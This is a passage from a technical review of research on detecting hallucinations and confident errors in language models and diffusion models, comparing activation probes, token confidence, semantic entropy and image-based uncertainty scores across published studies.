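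The researchers' most informative test is a small pilot on answers that the model wrote itself. Qwen2.5-7B answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions and got 370 wrong. The best single-layer probe had reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but when the researchers took δ from those answers and applied it to the model's own, the AUROC was 0.477. The mean shift between the model's own right and wrong answers was almost unrelated to δ, with a cosine similarity of −0.095.

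Lee and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to supplied answers. The pilot is a strong reason not to train a probe on supplied answers and then use it on what a model writes. It does not rule out a probe that works on a model's own answers. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on such answers, and the probes worked well on trivia.

Results on supplied answers also vary widely between studies. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, similar probes scored 0.656 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, 0.914 in Aiersilan's and 0.937 in Lee and colleagues', which used the base version of the model. On HaluEval, SAPLMA scored 0.54 in the re-test, while Aiersilan's similar probes scored at least 0.997. The studies used different prompts, answers and data splits, and these choices evidently matter more than the design of the probe.

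### Failure on new datasets

Even when a model wrote the answers itself, a probe can score well by recognising the task instead of the error. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this on RAGTruth, whose answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. The business descriptions contain errors far more often. Of those written by Llama 2 7B, 86% contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

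Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that calls every business description a hallucination and every other answer correct. Their results imply a test set of 450 answers, 150 per task. In it, 123 of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, as did 103 of the other 300 answers. The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations, or 54.4%, and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers, or 12.1%. For a rule with only two possible scores,

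AUROC = (1 + share of errors caught − share of correct answers flagged) / 2,

which gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712. SAPLMA's published result on the same data was 0.704, and that of the semantic entropy probe was 0.714. A probe can easily follow the same rule, since a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's activations identified the structured-data task perfectly.

Separating the tasks removes this shortcut. ReDeEP, a detector that uses attention and other internal signals, had an AUROC of 0.732 on all three tasks together, but only 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A logistic regression on the activations did better on each task, with 0.690, 0.638 and 0.656.

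Those scores are modest but higher than the roughly 0.47 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes reached on RAGTruth. One difference is that Llama 2 7B had written the answers it was tested on, while Llama 3.3 70B had not. The higher scores fit the idea that a model's internal state contains more information about errors when it wrote the text than when it only read it. But this is not a direct test, because the two studies also differ in their models, the number of answers and how they chose the layer.

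The probes mostly failed when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them on new data. The logistic regression trained on RAGTruth reached an AUROC of only 0.514 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and SAPLMA reached 0.552. Results were hardly better when the probes were trained on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested on another. The logistic regression's AUROC ranged from 0.446 to 0.560, although SAPLMA reached 0.653 when trained on summaries and tested on business descriptions. ReDeEP needs no such training, but it has settings to tune. Its AUROC on another dataset, Dolly, was 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth and 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly itself.

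Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same with DRIFT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, it usually performed close to chance and sometimes well below. The clear exception was a score of 0.725 when it was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. They interpret this as transfer between similar kinds of data, but HaluBench contains HaluEval examples, so it was hardly a new dataset.

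Detectors can also use shortcuts in the questions, as the Winobias results suggested. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that part of a detector's score can come from features of the question alone, such as a topic on which the model often fails, and that this part does not carry over to new subjects.

A shortcut that works for one task is less useful across many, which may partly explain why Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained on many subjects, transferred much better. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training or tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with simple rules, such as the one based on task type.

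## Errors the model makes with confidence

An answer can be right or wrong, and the model can be confident or uncertain about it, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the probabilities a model might give to two cities.

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Canberra 0.97, Sydney 0.02 | Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.40 |
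| Wrong | Sydney 0.97, Canberra 0.02 | Sydney 0.50, Canberra 0.40 |

Token confidence can give a right and a wrong answer the same score, so it detects errors only if the model is usually uncertain when it is wrong. Sampling more answers doesn't help with confident errors. If the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, ten sampled answers will all be Sydney about 74% of the time. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it is for a confident correct answer. Monte Carlo dropout changes the network, so it could reveal that the answer is unstable, but it will also fail to detect the error if every masked version of the network gives Sydney a high probability. A probe might still detect it, because hidden states contain more information than the final probabilities.

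### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested error detection on errors that a model repeats when resampled. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If the most probable answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. They then built one dataset in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which none were, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

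| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.633 | 0.819 | 0.624 | 0.846 |
| P(True) | 0.625 | 0.763 | 0.684 | 0.802 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.522 | 0.923 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.729 | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.899 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.927 |

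Semantic entropy's failure on these errors follows almost directly from how the researchers selected them. An error whose sixteen answers all have the same meaning has the lowest possible entropy, so it can at best tie with a right answer. Across four models, probes trained on the same question set reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. Activations therefore contain some information about errors that resampling cannot reveal, but less than about other errors.

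Self-consistent errors become a larger share of all errors as models grow. On SciQ, their number stayed level or rose slightly with model size, while the number of other errors fell sharply. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model and combined probes on both. For SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen itself reached 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and the two combined reached 0.879. Most of that gain comes from using a larger model as the checker. But a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached only 0.813 alone, still reached 0.845 when combined with the Qwen probe, so a weaker model can add information the first one lacks.

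Models sometimes make confident errors about facts they can state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times in a row. When they put harmless text before the same questions, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the model got some of them wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

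Confident errors recurred on the same questions under different prompts more often than chance would predict. This is more informative than the existence of such errors, because any imperfect score will leave some errors above its threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with token probability as the measure, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one of two prompts did so under both, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. In *HACK*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, probes trained specifically on confident errors of this kind did 1% to 5% better than general methods.

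### Recalling the wrong association

Activations during a confident error can resemble those during a right answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. A model can use that association to answer many questions about Obama correctly, but it may also use it to wrongly answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born.

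The researchers counted an error as driven by an association if blocking attention from the subject's name to the later tokens changed the model's prediction by more than the average for right answers. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this test. The name had less influence on the other errors, as when a model makes up a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, association errors | Llama 3 8B, other errors | Mistral 7B, association errors | Mistral 7B, other errors |
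|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row uses page views instead of the language model. Page views detect the other errors about as well as the answer's probability does, so much of the probe's 0.93 could come from recognising obscure subjects. Neither page views nor probability helps detect association errors, but the probe still does somewhat better than chance. Cheang and colleagues read only the last layer for this probe, and a middle layer might have done better.

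They also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made the other kind of error. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those with association errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly. Association errors also matter more for well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, they made up 14% of all answers and the other errors 34%, so about three in ten errors came from associations.

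### Separate features for uncertainty and for error

If the network represents uncertainty and error differently, it might be possible to find separate activations for each. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original state from that list. Only a few entries, called features, are active at once, so each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic.

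The researchers used published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The one for Llama turns each state of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. They took four-option questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy over the options. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the rest.

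The researchers classed features as uncertainty features if they were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and as incorrectness features if they were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. They called features that met both conditions confounded. They then switched features off to see whether the model's answers changed.

| Features | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of switching them off |
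|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | One feature lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Almost none on average |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 | A selected 55 raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% |

Switching off the 55 mixed features also cut Llama's average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. The model became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. About 37% of its answers were still wrong, and their average entropy was at most 0.55, the value it would have if every right answer had zero entropy. That is well below the earlier average of 0.824 for all answers, so the change probably made the remaining errors harder to detect from token confidence.

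A classifier that used three mixed features from layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers predicted whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.787. The researchers also used the classifier to decide when Llama should abstain. When they required an estimated 60% chance of being right, Llama answered 53% of the 7,021 test questions, and its accuracy was 81% on those, compared with 62% on the full set. It still gave about 690 wrong answers and withheld about 1,330 right ones.

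This is a good result for three features, but the entropy of the answer options reached 0.805 without any training. Abstaining when entropy is high would therefore probably work about as well, though it would require running all 32 layers. Patel and colleagues compared their rule only with adding an "I don't know" option, which raised accuracy to 63.7%. They tested the rule on all questions together, so the results do not measure how well the three features catch confident errors.

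Features associated only with incorrectness, the natural candidates for detecting confident errors, predicted correctness barely better than chance. They may not form a real category. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably passed by luck. When they instead split confident from uncertain questions at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most became mixed.

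### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

A probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels, and that may not be error itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced P(IK), for "I know", a prediction of whether a model can answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. Models trained to make this prediction did well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from such training.

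One study used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. A model's accuracy on each question was defined as the probability it gave to the right option. The researchers trained a linear probe together with LoRA adapters to predict this probability before the model answered, then tested it on topics missing from the training data. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with true accuracy. When the researchers asked the models without this training to state their accuracy, the correlation was 0.04.

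They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers,

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. H is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, the accuracy is 0.97, close to the consistency. If it is wrong, the accuracy is only 0.01, but the consistency is still 0.88.

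On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. They never fell below 25%, the level of guessing, and were far too high on many questions where the model's accuracy was close to zero. On arithmetic, the predictions for the same model had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, while the medical test covered new subjects such as ophthalmology. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine. Over all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction tended to track consistency instead of accuracy. Predictions also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle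 of the network, predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

Yax and colleagues compare tracking a model's consistency to first-person knowledge, because consistency depends on the model's own internal state. Tracking its accuracy is more like third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching which topics the model gets wrong.

An ordinary probe trained on right-or-wrong labels might learn how often the model is right on each topic, for questions similar to the probe's training data. For other questions, it might rely on how consistent the model's answers are, which token probabilities already measure and which is misleading when the model is confidently wrong. This would help explain why probes transfer poorly.

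The parallel is not exact, because the trained models made their predictions before answering, while many probes read the state afterwards and can respond to the particular answer. Tan and colleagues' probes are also a partial counterexample, since they still reached 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors when trained on one question set and tested on the other. Every error in that training data was self-consistent, so scoring hesitant answers highly would not have helped. Someone who wants to catch confident errors should therefore probably train the probe on them.

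### When the source is misleading

Misleading text in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible false statements. Three models (Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B) answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 with the original and 15 with the false version.

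The researchers then selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong when given the false one. The model's measured uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell further, even though the false passage conflicted with what it had learned.

Their measure treats the K largest logits at each token as evidence:

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (logit + 1).

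This uncertainty measure can differ even when token probabilities are the same. With K = 3, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an uncertainty of 3/6, or 0.5, while logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 3/36, or 0.083. Softmax gives both sets the same probabilities if these are the only tokens. The comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that misleading passages produce consistent errors than that they raise token probabilities.

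Zhou and colleagues also trained probes that average the hidden states of selected tokens. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the mean log-probability, then that of the probe.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.597 → 0.734 | 0.774 → 0.765 | 0.757 → 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.591 → 0.761 | 0.774 → 0.786 | 0.635 → 0.699 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.545 → 0.733 | 0.806 → 0.818 | 0.683 → 0.786 |

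The probes clearly helped on TruthfulQA and mathematics, but hardly at all on trivia. None of these tests used the rewritten passages, so they do not show that a probe can catch an error caused by misleading context. Such an error may be especially hard to catch, because the answer is false but agrees with the source. A probe that had learned to recognise unsupported answers would probably not flag it.

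### Confidence stored after an answer

Some activations seem to contain an assessment of the answer the model just gave. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions, along with the questions, and asked it to rate its confidence. The prompt has a newline after the answer, and the model's hidden state at that newline can depend on the question and the answer but not on anything later in the prompt.

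Adding a "high confidence" direction to the state at the newline raised the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Adding it one token after the newline had no effect. Copying the newline state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and the answer had not changed. The researchers conclude that the model forms its confidence right after the answer and retrieves it later. The stored states also predicted the ratings better than token log-probabilities alone.

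In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the newline state also helps the model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged whether each answer was right. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

A probe at the newline predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, but that figure measures agreement with the model's later judgement, not with the truth. A detector that copied the yes-or-no verdicts perfectly would catch 32% of the errors and flag 2% of the right answers, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.32 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.65. The log-probability of the original answer reached 0.76 at predicting whether it was right. (The strength of each verdict might carry more information than a plain yes or no.)

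Among the wrong answers alone, token log-probability could not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481). The confidence rating did better (0.737), and the newline probe did best (at least 0.89). Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed on a second attempt, the probe also weakly predicted which changes would succeed (0.614). The other measures combined did no better than chance on this task.

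The newline state also influences the verdict. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the newline state at layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only the newline state did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer holds much of the same information.

### Probes that ignore the question

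In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where probes on the answer get their information. They trained probes for 12 models on four sets of factual questions, then stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". The researchers call an answer question-anchored if blocking this attention changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it did not.

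They checked this division by giving the model only its answer, without the question. The probe's output changed a great deal for question-anchored answers and very little for answer-anchored ones. Replacing the subject of the question with another also changed far more verdicts in the question-anchored group. Question-anchored answers were more often right and tended to concern well-known subjects, while answer-anchored ones more often concerned rare subjects.

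Luo and colleagues describe both as ways the model encodes truthfulness, but that claim is too strong for the answer-anchored one. "Columbia" is the capital of South Carolina but not of North Carolina, so nobody can judge the answer without the question. A longer answer may repeat enough of the question to be checked, or contain an implausible detail. Otherwise, the probe must be using a clue that is only correlated with error, such as the kind of name that models produce when they are guessing. The division still helps with detection, as methods that treated the two groups differently improved the AUROC by up to 10%.

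### Does a successful probe show that the model knows it is wrong?

Researchers sometimes describe a successful probe as evidence that a model "knows" its answer is wrong. The argument needs several steps:

1. A probe on the model's activations can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.
2. It does so because the activations contain information about whether this particular answer is wrong.
3. The model uses that information.
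4. Having and using such information amounts to knowing that the answer is wrong.

Good evidence shows that probes can distinguish many wrong answers from right ones, but there is less evidence that they can do so when the model is confident in its wrong answer. The main alternative explanation for the probes' success is that they detect the question's difficulty or topic. On RAGTruth, for example, Dubanowska and colleagues' rule based on task type did about as well as published probes, although it used no information about individual answers.

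Several experiments help separate these explanations. In Cheang and colleagues' study, page views predict ordinary errors well, which supports the difficulty explanation for those errors. However, they predict association errors no better than chance, while the probe still detects these weakly. Comparing answers to the same question is a more direct test because it holds difficulty and topic constant. Orgad and colleagues' probe could pick out a rare right answer from repeated wrong ones, though their baseline was weak.

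In Kumaran and colleagues' follow-up, the model also judged answers it had not written. It rejected unrelated wrong answers much more reliably than plausible ones, so its assessment depended on the answer. After the researchers controlled for an estimate of P(IK), the newline probe still helped predict whether the model would change a wrong answer and whether the change would succeed. They also report that the probe's direction was almost at right angles to the P(IK) direction, but this is weaker evidence, since two such directions can still give correlated scores if the hidden states tend to vary along both together.

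Whether the model uses information about its errors depends on which activations carry it. The model uses the newline state, since changing that state changes its confidence ratings and verdicts. But switching off Patel and colleagues' incorrectness features had almost no effect, and Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no answers. A probe can therefore find a pattern that has little or no effect on what the model writes.

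Whether Gemma knows that its answer is wrong depends partly on what "know" means. When asked directly, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Even on a generous definition, knowing that those answers were wrong would require its activations to contain knowledge that its verdict contradicts. The claim is more plausible for the errors it rejected, because an assessment of the particular answer existed before Gemma was asked for a verdict and affected that verdict.

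Confident errors are hard to test this way, because under a single prompt a model can be confident in only one answer to a question. Changing the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the question stays the same, as Simhi and colleagues showed with harmless additions and Zhou and colleagues with false passages. A probe that distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones in such pairs could not be relying on the question's difficulty or topic. It could still be detecting the misleading prompt, so a fair test would also need cases in which the same kind of prompt left the answer correct.

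## Error signals in diffusion models

A diffusion model refines its whole output over many steps. To train an image model, engineers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats, often for 40 to 1,000 steps. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blank positions, called masks. At each step, it computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank position and fills in those where it is most confident.

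Neither kind of diffusion model has left-to-right token probabilities. In an ordinary language model, each token's probability takes the earlier text as given, so multiplying them gives the exact probability of the reply. A diffusion language model might fill in the tenth word before the second, or both at once, and it could have reached the same text in many other orders. The exact probability would be a sum over all these routes, so developers often report only a bound, as *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) explains.

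Each position still has a probability distribution over tokens, but the distribution changes from step to step, so a confidence score depends on which step it is taken from. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) computes the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, each taken at the step when the model fills in that token. This selection favours high probabilities, because at each step the model fills in only the remaining positions where it is most confident.

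### Comparing attempts at the same problem

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for error signals in the activations of six diffusion language models that write code. The largest, LLaDA-flash, has about 102 billion parameters, and most of the others have 7 or 8 billion. The main tasks came from MBPP+, a set of programming problems. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which run the program and check its results.

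The models made several attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept only problems with at least one pass and one failure. For each attempt, they averaged the hidden states of the response tokens at one layer. They then computed

direction = mean state of passing attempts − mean state of failing attempts,

and scored other attempts by how far their states lie along it. This is Lee and colleagues' mean shift with the sign reversed. The researchers tested the direction on problems that they had not used to compute it.

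They also compared attempts only within the same problem, which rules out problem difficulty as an explanation. Suppose a model passes four of five attempts at an easy problem and one of five at a hard one, and a probe detects only which problem is easy. The probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.80 over all 25 pairs of a pass and a failure, but 0.5 within each problem, where all the scores are tied. A within-problem AUROC above 0.5 must come from something that differs between the attempts.

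In the first comparison, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.67 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.81 for LLaDA-flash. The programs might still have differed in style or length, so the researchers also made small edits to working code, such as replacing < with <=. DiffuCoder's activations separated the edited programs that still passed from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 edited MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from another set, HumanEval+. Broad differences in style cannot explain these results. However, the model had not made these errors itself, and it may simply assign a lower probability to an edited program.

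The activations added little or nothing to token confidence as an error signal in the two models used for this comparison, DiffuCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right.

| Model | Probe | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy) |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | 0.798 (log-probability with the response masked) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | 0.703 (log-probability) |

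The DiffuCoder comparison used 95 attempts, five at each of 19 problems. With so few attempts, reversing the order of one correct and one incorrect attempt changes the average AUROC by at least 0.009, more than twice the probe's lead over entropy. Miglani and colleagues also chose the probe's layer by its AUROC on the same attempts they used for the reported results, which favours the probe. If they had chosen the layer on separate problems, entropy might well have scored higher. They did not test the probe and entropy together, so the probe could still contain some information that entropy lacks.

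Adding the direction to the activations during generation did not repair programs, and Roy and colleagues' steering similarly corrected no trivia answers. DiffuCoder's pass rate was 43.3% without steering, 38.8% when steered towards passing and 29.8% when steered towards failing. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single direction for "correct" is too general, because one program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm.

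### Entropy at the step that fills in a token

On factual questions, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, got good results from confidence alone by reading it at the right moment. Their score uses the entropy of each token only at the step that fills it in, and gives later steps more weight:

TRE = Σₜ (t/T) × (total entropy of the tokens filled in at step t),

where T is the number of steps. Suppose a model fills in one token at each of four steps, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. The score is 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.075 + 2.0 = 2.2. If the doubtful token had come first, it would be only about 0.8.

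Late tokens matter partly because these models fill in high-confidence words first, so a name with low confidence tends to come last. In one wrong answer, the invented name "Kykonos" appeared late, with a sharp rise in entropy.

Two other detectors use the full history of entropies and need labelled answers for training. *DynHD* (2026) measures how far the entropies depart from their expected course. *DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the entropies at all positions and steps as a set of interacting time series, and also uses the model's internal vectors for each token. The table gives AUROCs averaged over TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CSQA. The numbers come from two papers that used the same models and question sets.

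| Detector | Signal | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.549 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| TSV | Hidden states | 0.590 | 0.652 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of several answers | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| TRE | Entropy when filled in | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DynHD | Entropy at all steps | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | Entropy and internal vectors at all steps | 0.873 | 0.874 |

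The low scores for hidden states are weak evidence against probes, because neither TSV nor EigenScore is an ordinary linear probe trained on right-or-wrong labels.

Some of TRE's success may come from answer length, because the score is a sum and tends to rise with the number of words. On TriviaQA with LLaDA, TRE reached 0.822, while average entropy over all tokens reached 0.640. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that newly filled-in tokens carry the best signal, but the two scores differ both in which tokens they include and in whether they sum or average. TRE's extra weight on later steps mattered little, since weighting all steps equally still reached 0.811.

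### What counts as an error in a picture

Researchers who study images have to decide what makes a picture wrong. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, call a picture x a hallucination if it could not have come from the source of the training data, or

q(x) < ε,

where q is the probability density of real data and ε is zero or extremely small. They trained a model on simple images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its own images had two of the same shape.

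Malformed hands are the usual realistic example of an error in diffusion models. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts six fingers as an error because every hand in its training set has five. *RODS* (2025) also lists missing fingers, deformed palms and hands with the right number of fingers in an impossible arrangement.

This definition suits a model trained on one kind of picture. It works less well for a text-to-image model, since the user may want an impossible object. Such a model can also generate a flawless image of a cat when the prompt asks for a dog, which is more like an unfaithful summary than a visual defect such as an extra finger.

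### Variation along the generation path

Aithal and colleagues explain some of these errors by mode interpolation, in which a model produces something between two groups of training examples. In their simplest test, the training data were numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and the trained model sometimes produced numbers in the gaps. Removing noise correctly requires a function that jumps sharply halfway between two clusters, because a point just left of the middle belongs to one cluster and a point just right of it belongs to the other. A neural network learns a smoother function, which leaves some points between the clusters. When the researchers used the exact function instead of the network, no numbers appeared in the gaps.

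A stranded point should also be unstable. At every step, subtracting all the predicted noise gives the model's current estimate of the finished output. The researchers measured how much this estimate varies over a chosen range of steps:

variation = average of (estimate at step t − mean estimate)².

Estimates of 2.00, 2.01 and 1.99 have a variation of about 0.00007, while estimates of 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 have 0.06.

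A threshold on this score removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept 98% of the good outputs on the clustered numbers. On the shapes, both figures were 95%, and on hands they fell to 80% and 81%. The hand test had 40 images with the wrong number of fingers and 88 with five, so the filter would catch 32 bad images and discard about 17 good ones. The useful steps were the last 15 or 20 for the numbers but a much earlier stretch for the shapes, so a new application would need some labelled examples to find them.

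In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) repeated the hand test with another model and 128 images that people had labelled. They compared variation along the path with two alternatives. One slightly changes the starting noise 32 times and measures how much the finished image varies. It did slightly better than variation along the path but requires generating 32 more images.

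The other alternative, local intrinsic dimension, did clearly better than both. It estimates the number of independent ways an image can vary, according to the model. One adds a little noise to the finished image and measures the squared error of the model's noise prediction. Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The model can predict noise that moves a point off the sheet, but not noise within the sheet, because that leads to another valid point. If the noise is rescaled to have variance 1 in each direction, the expected squared error is 2, the dimension of the sheet. A hand with an extra finger has more ways to vary, which raises the estimate.

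The researchers chose the best range of steps for the path score and the best noise level for the dimension score using the same 128 images on which they tested the scores. Both results are therefore somewhat optimistic. The choice of layer in the code study affected its results in the same way.

Acting on this signal did correct errors, unlike steering in language models. When Sobieski and colleagues pushed images towards lower dimension near the end of generation, the share of hands with structural errors fell from 29.3% to 9.0%. These errors may be easier to fix, since removing a stray finger only requires suppressing something, whereas correcting a trivia answer requires the right fact.

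Their small test on Stable Diffusion XL, a general text-to-image model, was less successful. On a prompt chosen because it often produced bad hands, errors fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, and no single setting worked for every image. The researchers suspect that a normal hand against a complicated pattern can have as high a dimension as a deformed hand on a plain background. If so, using one threshold for all prompts would cause some complex but correct images to be flagged as errors.

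### Variation across perturbed weights

In *BayesDiff*, Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how much an image depends on the network's exact weights. Like Yang and colleagues with their adapters, they fitted a Gaussian distribution around trained weights, but only those of the last layer. They tracked the resulting uncertainty through the generation steps and summed it over all pixels. Keeping the 50,000 least uncertain of 60,000 generated images improved quality only slightly. On one model, FID, the usual quality measure, fell from 7.24 for a random selection to 6.81. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The method mostly flagged cluttered backgrounds.

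In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) drew five sets of last-layer weights from the same kind of distribution and generated an image with each, always from the same starting noise. They measured how much the images differed using CLIP, a network that represents images by their content, instead of comparing pixels. Semantic entropy similarly measures how much generated texts differ in meaning.

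The table shows the results of generating 12,000 images and keeping 10,000. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated set covers. The last row is a score that compares each image with a reference set of real images.

| Selection | FID, ADM | FID, U-ViT | Precision, U-ViT | Recall, U-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
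| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Generative uncertainty clearly beat BayesDiff, and it had a better FID than the realism score on one of the two models. But these results are for whole sets of images. No one labelled individual images as good or bad, so there is no AUROC to compare with those for text.

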